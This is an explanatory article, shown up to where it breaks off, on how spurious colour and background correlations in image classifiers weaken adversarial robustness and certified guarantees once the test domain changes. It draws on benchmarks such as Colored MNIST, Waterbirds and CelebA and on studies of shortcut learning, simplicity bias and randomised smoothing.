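# Why spurious colour and background correlations undermine adversarial robustness when the test domain changes

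## Two kinds of robustness and the image sets used to study them

An image classifier is a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples, and it can pick up any pattern in them that helps to predict the label, even if the pattern has nothing to do with what the label means. Suppose a classifier has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high digits (5 to 9), and most of the high digits in its training images happen to be red while most of the low ones are green. A model that uses only colour will label most of these images correctly.

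Given a red 7, such a model outputs "high". It still outputs "high" if an attacker changes every pixel slightly to cause an error, because small changes do not turn red into green. A tester would record the prediction as correct and robust. Suppose the images then come from another source, in which most high digits are green. A green 7 has the same shape as the red one, but the model outputs "low" even on the unaltered image, and it keeps giving that wrong answer under small changes. Robustness measured in one domain, that is, on one source of data, can therefore fail to carry over to another.

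### Robustness to small perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with reporting in 2014 that imperceptible changes can fool deep networks. To say how small a change is, researchers write it as δ, a list with one number for each pixel in each colour channel, and measure the list with a norm:

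$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓ1 norm adds up all the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The attack budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use.

An attack budget means little unless its norm is given. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the coloured digits in which each image has 14 by 14 pixels and two colour channels, or 392 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets an attacker shift all 392 by 0.1, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.98 and an ℓ1 total of 39.2. An ℓ1 budget of 1 would be used up by changing a single number from 0 to 1.

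Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. If the attacker may leave an image unchanged, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images. When an attack fails to cause a misclassification, a better attack might still succeed. A certified guarantee rules this out by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction.

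Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss L over the training distribution D. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside that average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step simulates an attack by searching, for each training image x with label y, for the δ within the budget that most increases the loss of the model f. It usually does this by following the gradient of the loss and pulling δ back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Xin and colleagues show that, for small ε, the objective is roughly the standard loss plus ε times the average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, so the procedure favours models whose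 loss changes slowly around each training image. The formula involves only D, the distribution that supplied the training data, with no second domain, and it does not by itself determine whether the resulting model relies on colour more or less than before.

### Robustness to a change of domain

A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls domains "environments", which can differ in place, time or measuring conditions. Its thought experiment about cows and camels has become the standard illustration of a spurious correlation. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can keep its training error low by classifying the landscape, but then it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

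Ordinary test sets tend to hide the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues recall that the original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST, the popular set derived from it, mixed the writers so that training and test images would resemble each other. This mixing discards information about what stays stable from one source to the next.

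A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label in every domain. A spurious feature, or shortcut, correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, write an image as x = ρ(z_inv, z_e), where ρ is the process that turns core features z_inv and spurious features z_e into pixels. For telling waterbirds from landbirds, they count webbed feet and feather colour as core and a watery scene as spurious. Colour is spurious for digits, however, so whether a property is a shortcut depends on the task. Using context is not always a fault. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, note that people rely on context too, and call a spurious feature harmful when it can trigger a class prediction by itself, with no object of that class in the image.

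The coloured digit shows how much the two kinds of robustness differ. Moving one fully inked pixel from the red channel to the green changes two numbers by 1 each, so recolouring a digit with forty such pixels moves it by 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 8.9 in ℓ2 and 80 in ℓ1. A model that withstands every perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.1 around every red 7 could still misclassify a green 7.

Domains can differ in more than one way, and Ye and colleagues separate two of them. In a correlation shift, the same values of a spurious feature occur in both domains but go with the labels differently, as when red digits stop being mostly high. In a diversity shift, some values of a non-core feature occur in only one of the domains, as when a model trained on photographs meets pencil sketches. Write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution of a non-core feature z. Let S be the set of values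 that occur in one domain only, and T the set that occurs in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. A value that hardly ever occurs in one of the domains counts for little because of the square root.

As an example of the second formula, suppose red and green are equally common in both domains, and colour matches the label in 85% of training images and 10% of test images. Each colour has a square-root weight of ½, and the label probabilities given that colour differ by 0.75 for each of the two labels. Summing the weighted differences and halving the total gives a correlation shift of 0.75. The diversity shift is zero because both domains contain the same colours.

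Nobody can list the features of real images in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which domain a labelled image came from, and apply the two formulas to the features it extracts. For the coloured digits, they estimate a correlation shift of 0.55 ± 0.13 and no diversity shift. For PACS, a set of seven classes shown as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, they estimate a diversity shift of 0.81 and no correlation shift. These estimates are rough, as one medical set came out at 1.07 ± 0.80 on a scale that ends at 1. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that looks almost identical to the widely used photograph collection ImageNet, has an estimated correlation shift of 0.49 from the original, so such shifts also occur outside artificial datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) also distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift, and traces the latter to a hidden variable that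 is correlated with both the labels and some of the features.

Correlation shifts also vary in degree, since a correlation can weaken, vanish or reverse. Lynch and colleagues define reversal as a positive correlation between feature and label in training that becomes negative at test. Image sets differ considerably in which of these shifts they include.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from the greyscale digits of MNIST. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped it with probability 0.25 to get the final label, which the model has to predict. They then flipped a copy of the final label, with a probability that depends on the domain, to get a colour code, and coloured the digit red if the code was 1 and green if it was 0. The colour flip has probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other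 and 0.9 in the test domain, so colour agrees with the final label in 80%, 90% and 10% of images respectively. The correlation between colour and label is therefore reversed in the test domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports 30,000 images in each training domain and 10,000 in the test domain.

The 25% label noise is meant to make colour a better predictor than shape in training. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour agrees with it in about 85% of the pooled training data. A model that ignores colour can therefore expect no more than 75% accuracy in any domain. Because of the noise, a model can also read a digit correctly and still be marked wrong. In one variant without the noise, from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), the digit fixes the label and the correlation comes from selection. The procedure draws a colour at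 random and keeps the image with one probability if colour and digit class agree, and with the complementary probability if they do not.

Papers also differ in which colour they pair with which class. *Fishr* (2021) pairs green with the high digits in training, while the original pairs red with them. This doesn't change the task, but anyone comparing examples across papers should check which pairing each one uses.

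### Birds and faces

Waterbirds applies the same idea to photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of images in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection along hand-made outlines and pasted them onto scenes from the Places collection. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both, so the correlation is removed but not reversed.

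CelebA consists of real portraits, not composite images. According to *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced the set, it has about 200,000 images of ten thousand celebrities, and a professional labelling company marked each image for forty attributes. Any two of these attributes can serve as label and shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues use blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Ghosal and colleagues use grey hair, and 3,208 of their 4,010 grey-haired training images show men. Other studies pair hair colour with smiling, so readers cannot tell from "CelebA" in the title of a results table which correlation a study tested.

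Label and spurious feature together sort the images into groups, and the lowest accuracy among them is the worst-group accuracy. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes:

| Set | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
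| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

In CelebA, women make up over 94% of the blond training images, as *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) also points out, but only about 52% of the others. Almost no men in these data are blond, but three in four women are not blond either, so being male predicts hair colour better than being female does. The official test set has the same skew as the training set, so it is not a new domain, and its 180 blond men provide most of the information about the shortcut. To create a real shift, Ye and colleagues regrouped the images. Women account for about 96% and 92% of the blond faces in their two training domains, and their test domain has 362 images in each of the four groups. They estimate its correlation shift at 0.29.

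The average test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues report for Waterbirds can mislead. The test set is balanced but the training set is not, so they weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. The average therefore reflects performance in the training domain, even though it is computed from balanced test images.

Lynch and colleagues argue that Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task do not test a model on an unseen domain, and that Colored MNIST is too simple to represent the backgrounds of real photographs. Their image set, Spawrious, has 152,064 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six types of location. In its one-to-one versions, each breed appears on its typical background in 97% of the images in one training domain and 87% in the other. In the test images, each breed appears only on a background it never had in training.

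### Objects on varied backgrounds

In ImageNet-9, the correlation comes from the photographs themselves. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. They then separated objects from backgrounds with a segmentation algorithm and recombined them. In Mixed-Same, each object sits on a background from another image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it carries no information about the label. In Mixed-Next, the background always comes from the next class on the list, so it is consistently misleading.

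The difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand isolates the effect of the background's class, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background in both sets. Xiao and colleagues advise against comparing Mixed-Rand with the untouched photographs, which lack these flaws, because the flaws might themselves cause a model to make errors. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) also uses Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, and matches the two versions of each object so that its pixels, position and scale stay fixed while the background changes.

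ObjectNet is more realistic but lacks that control. Barbu and colleagues had crowd workers use a mobile app to photograph objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) describes a test-only set of 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in the shared categories and notes that ObjectNet scenes often contain several objects, whereas ImageNet scenes often contain a single isolated one. Because background, pose, viewpoint and clutter all change together, a drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet shows that a model depends on something in the old domain, but cannot show that it depends on the background.

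DomainNet mainly tests diversity shift. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected about 0.6 million images of 345 kinds of object in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. For every style except quick drawings, they searched the web for the object's name together with the style's name and kept only images that two annotators both approved. The quick drawings come from players of an online drawing game, 500 for each category. A few pen strokes have no photographic texture and hardly any background, so these features take values that are absent from the training data of a model trained on photographs. Ye and colleagues estimate a diversity shift of 0.43 for the set and a correlation shift of only 0.08. Good results on DomainNet are therefore little evidence of how a method performs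 when a familiar background appears with a different label.

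## How a shortcut is learned and how its reversal removes the margin

### Why colour outweighs shape in the coloured digits

Colored MNIST is the clearest example of why training settles on a shortcut, because all its probabilities are set by design. In the pooled training data, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour about 85%.

A predictor with two clues can weigh them by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a clue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

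$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}=1.10\ \text{(shape)},\qquad \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}=1.73\ \text{(colour)}$$

Errors in the two clues are independent, and the two labels are about equally common, so the log-odds add. If shape and colour both point to "high", the total is 2.83, which corresponds to a probability of 94%. If shape points to "high" and colour to "low", the total is 1.10 − 1.73 = −0.63, and "low" is the better answer with a probability of 65%. The predictor with the fewest errors therefore follows colour whenever the two conflict. Shape affects the predictor's confidence but never changes its answer, so its accuracy is 85%, the same as with colour alone.

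In the test domain, colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images, and the same predictor has 10% accuracy. In the 30% of test images where shape and colour indicate the same label, it gives its answer a 94% probability but is right only a quarter of the time.

Real networks come close to relying on colour alone, which would give 85% accuracy in the training domains and 10% in the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% and 17.1% after standard training. The networks probably exceeded 85% in training because they memorised some of the noisy labels, and since they exceeded 10% in the test domain, shape must have decided some cases. A network that received only greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test domain, close to the 75% ceiling for shape alone. Shape was therefore easy enough to learn, and the networks trained on coloured images failed because colour was also available.

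Favouring colour over shape fits the training objective, because colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time in both training domains, while label noise limits shape to 75%. Without that noise, shape would always match the label and colour would add no information, so the log-odds argument would predict a model that ignores colour.

Most real tasks resemble the noiseless case, in which the core feature determines the label. For example, a bird's body shows whether it is a waterbird. Standard training can still fail on such tasks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds reached 88.8% accuracy on images distributed like the training data, but only 32.2% in the worst group. Missing information in the core feature therefore cannot fully explain the failure.

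### The preference for simple features

Neural networks learn shortcuts partly because they tend to learn whatever is easiest to compute. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that separates the classes at a single threshold needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four and is therefore more complex, even if it predicts the label equally well.

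They then built images with a simple half, a handwritten digit, above a complex half, a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. To find out which half a network used, they shuffled one half at a time among the test images, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the digits reduced four standard architectures to chance accuracy, while shuffling the photographs had essentially no effect on their outputs. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the complex half was learnable, but the networks did not use it when the digit was present.

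This preference can be strong enough to reduce accuracy. In one synthetic dataset, a classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature alone, but 100% using any one of the complex features. Networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and reached about 95%, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

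The experiments show what can happen when designers keep the features separate. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that a photograph's background is "simple" in the same sense, but the experiments do not establish this. The hypothesis is plausible, since a network can detect a green landscape from average pixel values but needs the arrangement of many pixels to detect a cow. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations had been limited to partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

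### The pull of the widest margin

Simplicity is only one reason classifiers learn shortcuts. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) excludes it by studying linear classifiers on tasks where the core features always determine the label and are as easy to use as the shortcut. The shortcut is a spurious feature with two values, such as a green or yellow background, that agrees with the label with probability p.

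In the simplest version of such a task, the core feature equals the label, and both the label and the spurious feature are either +1 or −1. The training data then occupy four points, two for each class. On this toy dataset, the boundary with the widest margin is the desired one because it separates the classes by the core feature alone, however rare the exceptions to the shortcut are.

Some real images are much harder to classify than others. Among the weight vectors that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the one with the smallest norm has the widest margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed, on features from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), that this smallest norm grows with the number of training images. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more hard cases.

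That growth makes the shortcut worthwhile. A classifier can fit every image with core features, which takes a large norm. Alternatively, it can put some weight on the spurious feature to help the majority over the line, and then needs core weights mainly for the few images that break the pattern. In Waterbirds these exceptions number 240 out of 4,795. Let r be the norm needed to fit the exceptions with core features, divided by the norm needed to fit everything with them. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the widest-margin classifier satisfies

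$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1$$

With r = 0.04, the spurious feature's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing that feature lowers the score of a majority image by twice the weight, so an image with a score of 1 falls to −0.2 or below and the prediction becomes wrong. With r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and the same image keeps a score of at least 0.78. A stronger correlation leaves fewer exceptions, which makes r smaller and moves the classifier towards the first case.

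Gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting weights step by step to lower the loss, adds a further pull. It appears even on the four-point dataset, where the widest margin ignores the shortcut. At the start, every image has about the same influence, so the weights move in proportion to how well each feature agrees with the label on average. If the shortcut holds in 95% of the images, the core weight moves by 1 for every 0.9 that the spurious weight moves. For very small steps, an exponential loss and weights that start at zero, the weights after training time t are

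$$w_{\text{core}}=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big],\qquad w_{\text{sp}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$$

The spurious weight rises to half the log-odds of the shortcut, 1.47 for p = 0.95, and stays there. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with time. The model's relative reliance on the shortcut therefore falls slowly, from a spurious weight that is 24% of the core weight at t = 1,000 to one that is 11% at t = 1,000,000.

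Nagarajan and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. They started from a dataset in which the shortcut was right and wrong equally often, then copied the images in which it was right until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying images does not change which boundary has the widest margin, but networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, both with digits and with CIFAR-10 photographs.

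In Shah and colleagues' data, the model misses the widest margin because it learns only the simplest feature, whereas in Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis the widest-margin classifier itself uses the shortcut. Both can be true of different data. A procedure that only enlarges margins on the training images might help in the first case but would not remove the shortcut in the second.

### When a stronger imbalance helps

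Li and colleagues describe how, later in training, the loss on majority images usually becomes nearly flat once a network fits them through the shortcut. Further training on those images then does little to teach core features, and the network tends to memorise the remaining exceptions. The standard remedy is to balance the data so that the shortcut no longer helps predict the label.

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a setting in which balanced data was the worst choice. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest of the five is odd or even. This shortcut was always wrong on the 2,048 test sequences, and a run succeeded if the model classified all of them correctly at some checkpoint.

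When the shortcut was right in half of the training data, none of the 30 runs with two layers and two attention heads succeeded. The success rate rose to 43% when the shortcut was right in 70% of the data, and to 77% at 90%. For one-layer models with one head, the success rate fell from 33% with balanced data to 0% at the strongest imbalance.

The proposed mechanism starts from the same flattening that Li and colleagues describe. Once the shortcut fits the majority, nearly all of the remaining training signal comes from the exceptions. In the two-layer, two-head models at 90%, the exceptions' combined gradient ended up about 17 times as large as that of the other examples. Unlike a one-layer model, a two-layer model appears to have room to learn the true rule while it still has the shortcut. Chou and Hoang say this explanation is consistent with their measurements, but they have not yet tested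 it by intervening directly.

The result is an exception to the rule that stronger correlations do more harm, but it probably has little bearing on coloured digits. In the balanced data the largest number carried no information, so the models that failed there did so because the rule was hard to learn, not because they relied on a shortcut. Digit shape is not that hard to learn, as the greyscale network shows. The benefit was also unstable. Under stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached full accuracy at 90%, but 15 of them later fell back. On one of the four tasks, a one-layer model did better than every two-layer model.

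### Background dependence in large pretrained models

Pretraining on more images can greatly reduce reliance on backgrounds. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned two transformers of identical design on Waterbirds. The one pretrained on 12.8 million images reached 89.3% accuracy in the worst group, and the one pretrained on 1.3 million reached 44.6%. When the experimenters put the same bird on a different background, 93.9% of the first model's correct predictions stayed the same, compared with 71.9% of the second's. The models also differed in how their pretraining images were augmented, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap.

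Yet newer models with far larger training sets still have trouble with these birds. CLIP and SigLIP 2 learn from images paired with text, and can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, without any training on the task. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested both on Waterbirds in this way:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
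|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.5% | 51.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 72.4% | 50.9% |

Guessing between the two classes would give 50%. Neither model had been trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, so any link between birds and backgrounds must have come from pretraining. The worst-group figure alone does not prove such a link, because one kind of bird might be harder to classify. Zaazou and Thomas therefore also pasted objects onto backgrounds 300,000 times and compared each model's representation of the composite with the sum of its representations of the object and the background. The average similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, against 0.72 to 0.75 for networks of similar design trained on labelled images. Background information thus remains prominent in these representations, and a classifier can use it, but the experiment did not measure how often that happens.

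In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested more kinds of object. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average, but three classes lost almost nothing and three others lost more than 50 points. Some of the loss may come from the editing itself, because the edited images are compared with the original photographs, a comparison Xiao and colleagues advised against for their own composites.

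The same paper also gives the strongest evidence that backgrounds do not explain every error. CLIP was blocked from using one region of an image at a time, and the drop in the image's match with the predicted class showed whether the object or its surroundings drove the prediction. By this measure, backgrounds drove only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, while confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, accounted for 46.6%.

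They also applied the method to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set with unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds caused a similarly small share of the errors in both sets, 6.23% and 7.26%, so most of the extra errors in the hard set must have had other causes, such as pose.

These findings are compatible with the large drop on edited images. In ordinary photographs the background usually fits the object, so relying on it tends to give correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that CLIP recognised by the water around it. Counting errors in the old domain misses such cases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) reports that CLIP matches a picture more closely to "scientist" when the person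 is in a traditional laboratory, another dependence that ordinary accuracy would not reveal.

Robots, whose training data often come from many separate collections, can also learn shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

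They explain how merging datasets creates such a link even if each dataset is free of it. For two collections that share neither tasks nor viewpoints, the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of both collections' task and viewpoint entropies, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each collection, C is 0 and the viewpoint fully determines the task. With 16 equally common tasks and 16 equally common viewpoints in each, C is 16 and the value falls to 0.2. Variety within each collection and overlap between collections both weaken the shortcut.

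### What a reversal does to the margin

A linear model with two features is enough to show how such reliance affects robustness. Let the average input be (1, 2) for one class and (−1, −2) for the other, with the core feature first. The spurious feature separates the classes twice as widely as the core feature, as a vivid colour might. For an input x with label y = ±1 and a classifier with weights w, the margin is

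$$m=\frac{y\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}$$

The weights (1, 2) give the widest possible separation between the two averages. With these weights, the input (1, 2) has a score of 1 + 4 = 5. The norm of the weights is 2.24, so the margin is also 2.24. If the spurious feature then reverses, the input becomes (1, −2). Its score is 1 − 4 = −3 and its margin is −1.34, so the prediction is wrong even without an attack.

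The weights (3, 1) rely more on the core feature. Their margin is 5/3.16 = 1.58 before the reversal and 1/3.16 = 0.32 after it. The prediction is still correct after the reversal, but moving the input a distance of 0.32, from (1, −2) to (0.7, −2.1), brings the score to zero, and any further movement in that direction changes the prediction. Before the reversal, an attacker would have needed a perturbation five times as long. Weights on the core feature alone give a margin of 1 in both domains.

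We can convert margins into accuracies by assuming that inputs are normally distributed around their class averages, with standard deviation 1 in each direction. The robust accuracies below are for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Domain | Margin at the class average | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | old | 2.24 | 98.7% | 95.9% |
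| (1, 2) | reversed | −1.34 | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| (3, 1) | old | 1.58 | 94.3% | 86.0% |
| (3, 1) | reversed | 0.32 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| (1, 0) | either | 1.00 | 84.1% | 69.1% |

A reversal makes some predictions wrong and leaves others correct but vulnerable to attack. This vulnerability is clearest in the model with weights (3, 1). In the old domain, about 91% of its correct predictions withstand the attack, but after the reversal only about 68% do. Its clean accuracy falls by 32 points and its robust accuracy by 43, so checking only clean accuracy in the new domain would underestimate the loss.

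In the old domain, the more a model in the table relies on the spurious feature, the more robust it looks, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. At a budget of 1.5, an attacker could flip the core-only model's prediction at the class average but not those of the other two. The shortcut does increase resistance to small perturbations in this domain, because it moves the classes further apart. A certified radius computed in the old domain includes this extra distance, and adversarial training may favour the shortcut because it provides that distance.

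Whether a shortcut lowers robustness even without a domain shift depends on how widely it separates the classes. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the simple feature did lower robustness without a shift, because the networks did not use many other features that together would have separated the classes much more widely. When Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation to fool a network on many images at once, 99.3% of it fell on the handwritten digit rather than the photograph. Red and green ink, by contrast, separate the classes widely on their own.

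A correlation can do harm without reversing completely. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear model with the same division into core and spurious features, but in its new domain the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. If the second feature in the example above were 2 or −2 at random, half of the inputs would keep their old margin and half would have the margin from the reversed case. Clean accuracy would be about 54% for the weights (1, 2) and would stay at 84.1% for the core-only model.

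### How far a change of colour moves an image

Robustness tests in the old domain miss all this because a change of domain moves images much further than an attack budget allows. Let g be the greyscale digit, written as a list of pixel values. A red digit has g in the red channel and zeros in the green one, and recolouring swaps the two. The red channel changes by −g and the green channel by +g, so

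$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\|g\|_2^2+\|g\|_2^2}=\sqrt2\,\|g\|_2$$

Recolouring therefore moves an image further in ℓ2 distance than erasing the digit would. The digit with forty inked pixels has an ℓ2 norm of 6.3, so its recolouring distance is 8.9. The ℓ2 budgets commonly used for small images are a fraction of that. In the ℓ∞ norm, the recolouring distance is 1, while tests on MNIST commonly allow 0.3.

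This distance leaves room for a colour-based model to be robust around both the red 7 and the green 7. The regions of constant prediction around them cannot overlap, so the two margins can add up to at most the recolouring distance. For the forty-pixel digit, equal margins can each be as large as about 4.5.

Replacing the background changes an image by a still larger distance. If the background fills three quarters of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, and replacing it changes each affected value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance is about 100. Robustness to small perturbations does not cover such a shift, and neither would a somewhat larger budget. A budget large enough to include recolouring would also allow an attacker to erase the digit, making it impossible for any classifier to identify it reliably.

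### Backgrounds and robustness in CIFAR-10

The fragile kind of failure also occurs with photographs and in adversarially trained models. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, 2021) found large differences in robustness between the classes of CIFAR-10. Under a standard gradient-based attack, one adversarially trained model kept 71.6% accuracy on cars but only 25.3% on cats. Cats were the weakest class in nearly every combination of attack and defence they tried.

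The cat images that best resisted attack had plain white backgrounds. Replacing the background with white in all 1,000 cat test images, without changing the model, raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3% under a somewhat stronger attack. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 71.0% to 74.2%. Clean accuracy alone would therefore have given little sign that the background mattered, much as it understates the change for the weights (3, 1).

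The types of error changed as well as their number. Under attack, the model mistook 254 cats for dogs in the original images and 136 when the cats were on a white background. The number of cats it mistook for aeroplanes rose from 34 to 76, perhaps because many aeroplanes in the training data appear against a bright, empty sky.

Tian and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a more controlled test, where they gave each class of MNIST digits one of a few background colours. After adversarial training, attacks mostly turned a digit into another digit with the same background colour. This pattern was much weaker for unperturbed images. A background that several classes share cannot identify a digit, but it seems to influence which wrong classes a small perturbation can reach.

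The cat experiment is weaker evidence for a spurious correlation than the digit test. White backgrounds remove clutter along with any misleading cue, and the study did not try other natural backgrounds. The cats' increased robustness could therefore come from removing a background that the model associated with dogs, or from leaving the attack less detail to exploit.

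## Certified guarantees when the correlation reverses

A linear model's margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the prediction changes, can be calculated with a formula, but calculating it exactly for a deep network is impractical. Randomised smoothing instead turns the network into a slightly different classifier whose margin has a provable lower limit, called the certified radius. The proof holds in every domain, so it is easy to overestimate how useful a certificate is once a shortcut has reversed.

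### How randomised smoothing works

To classify an image, the procedure makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The most frequent answer becomes the prediction of the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing that prediction. Suppose that, under the noise, the network outputs the most likely class with probability p_A and the next most likely class with probability p_B. The prediction then stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

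$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. In a two-class task, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.25, a top-class probability of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, and a probability of 0.60 gives 0.06.

The proof looks for the worst network that is compatible with the measured probability. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and some of them may cross into the region of another class. The top class loses most if the boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. In that case its probability falls to

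$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

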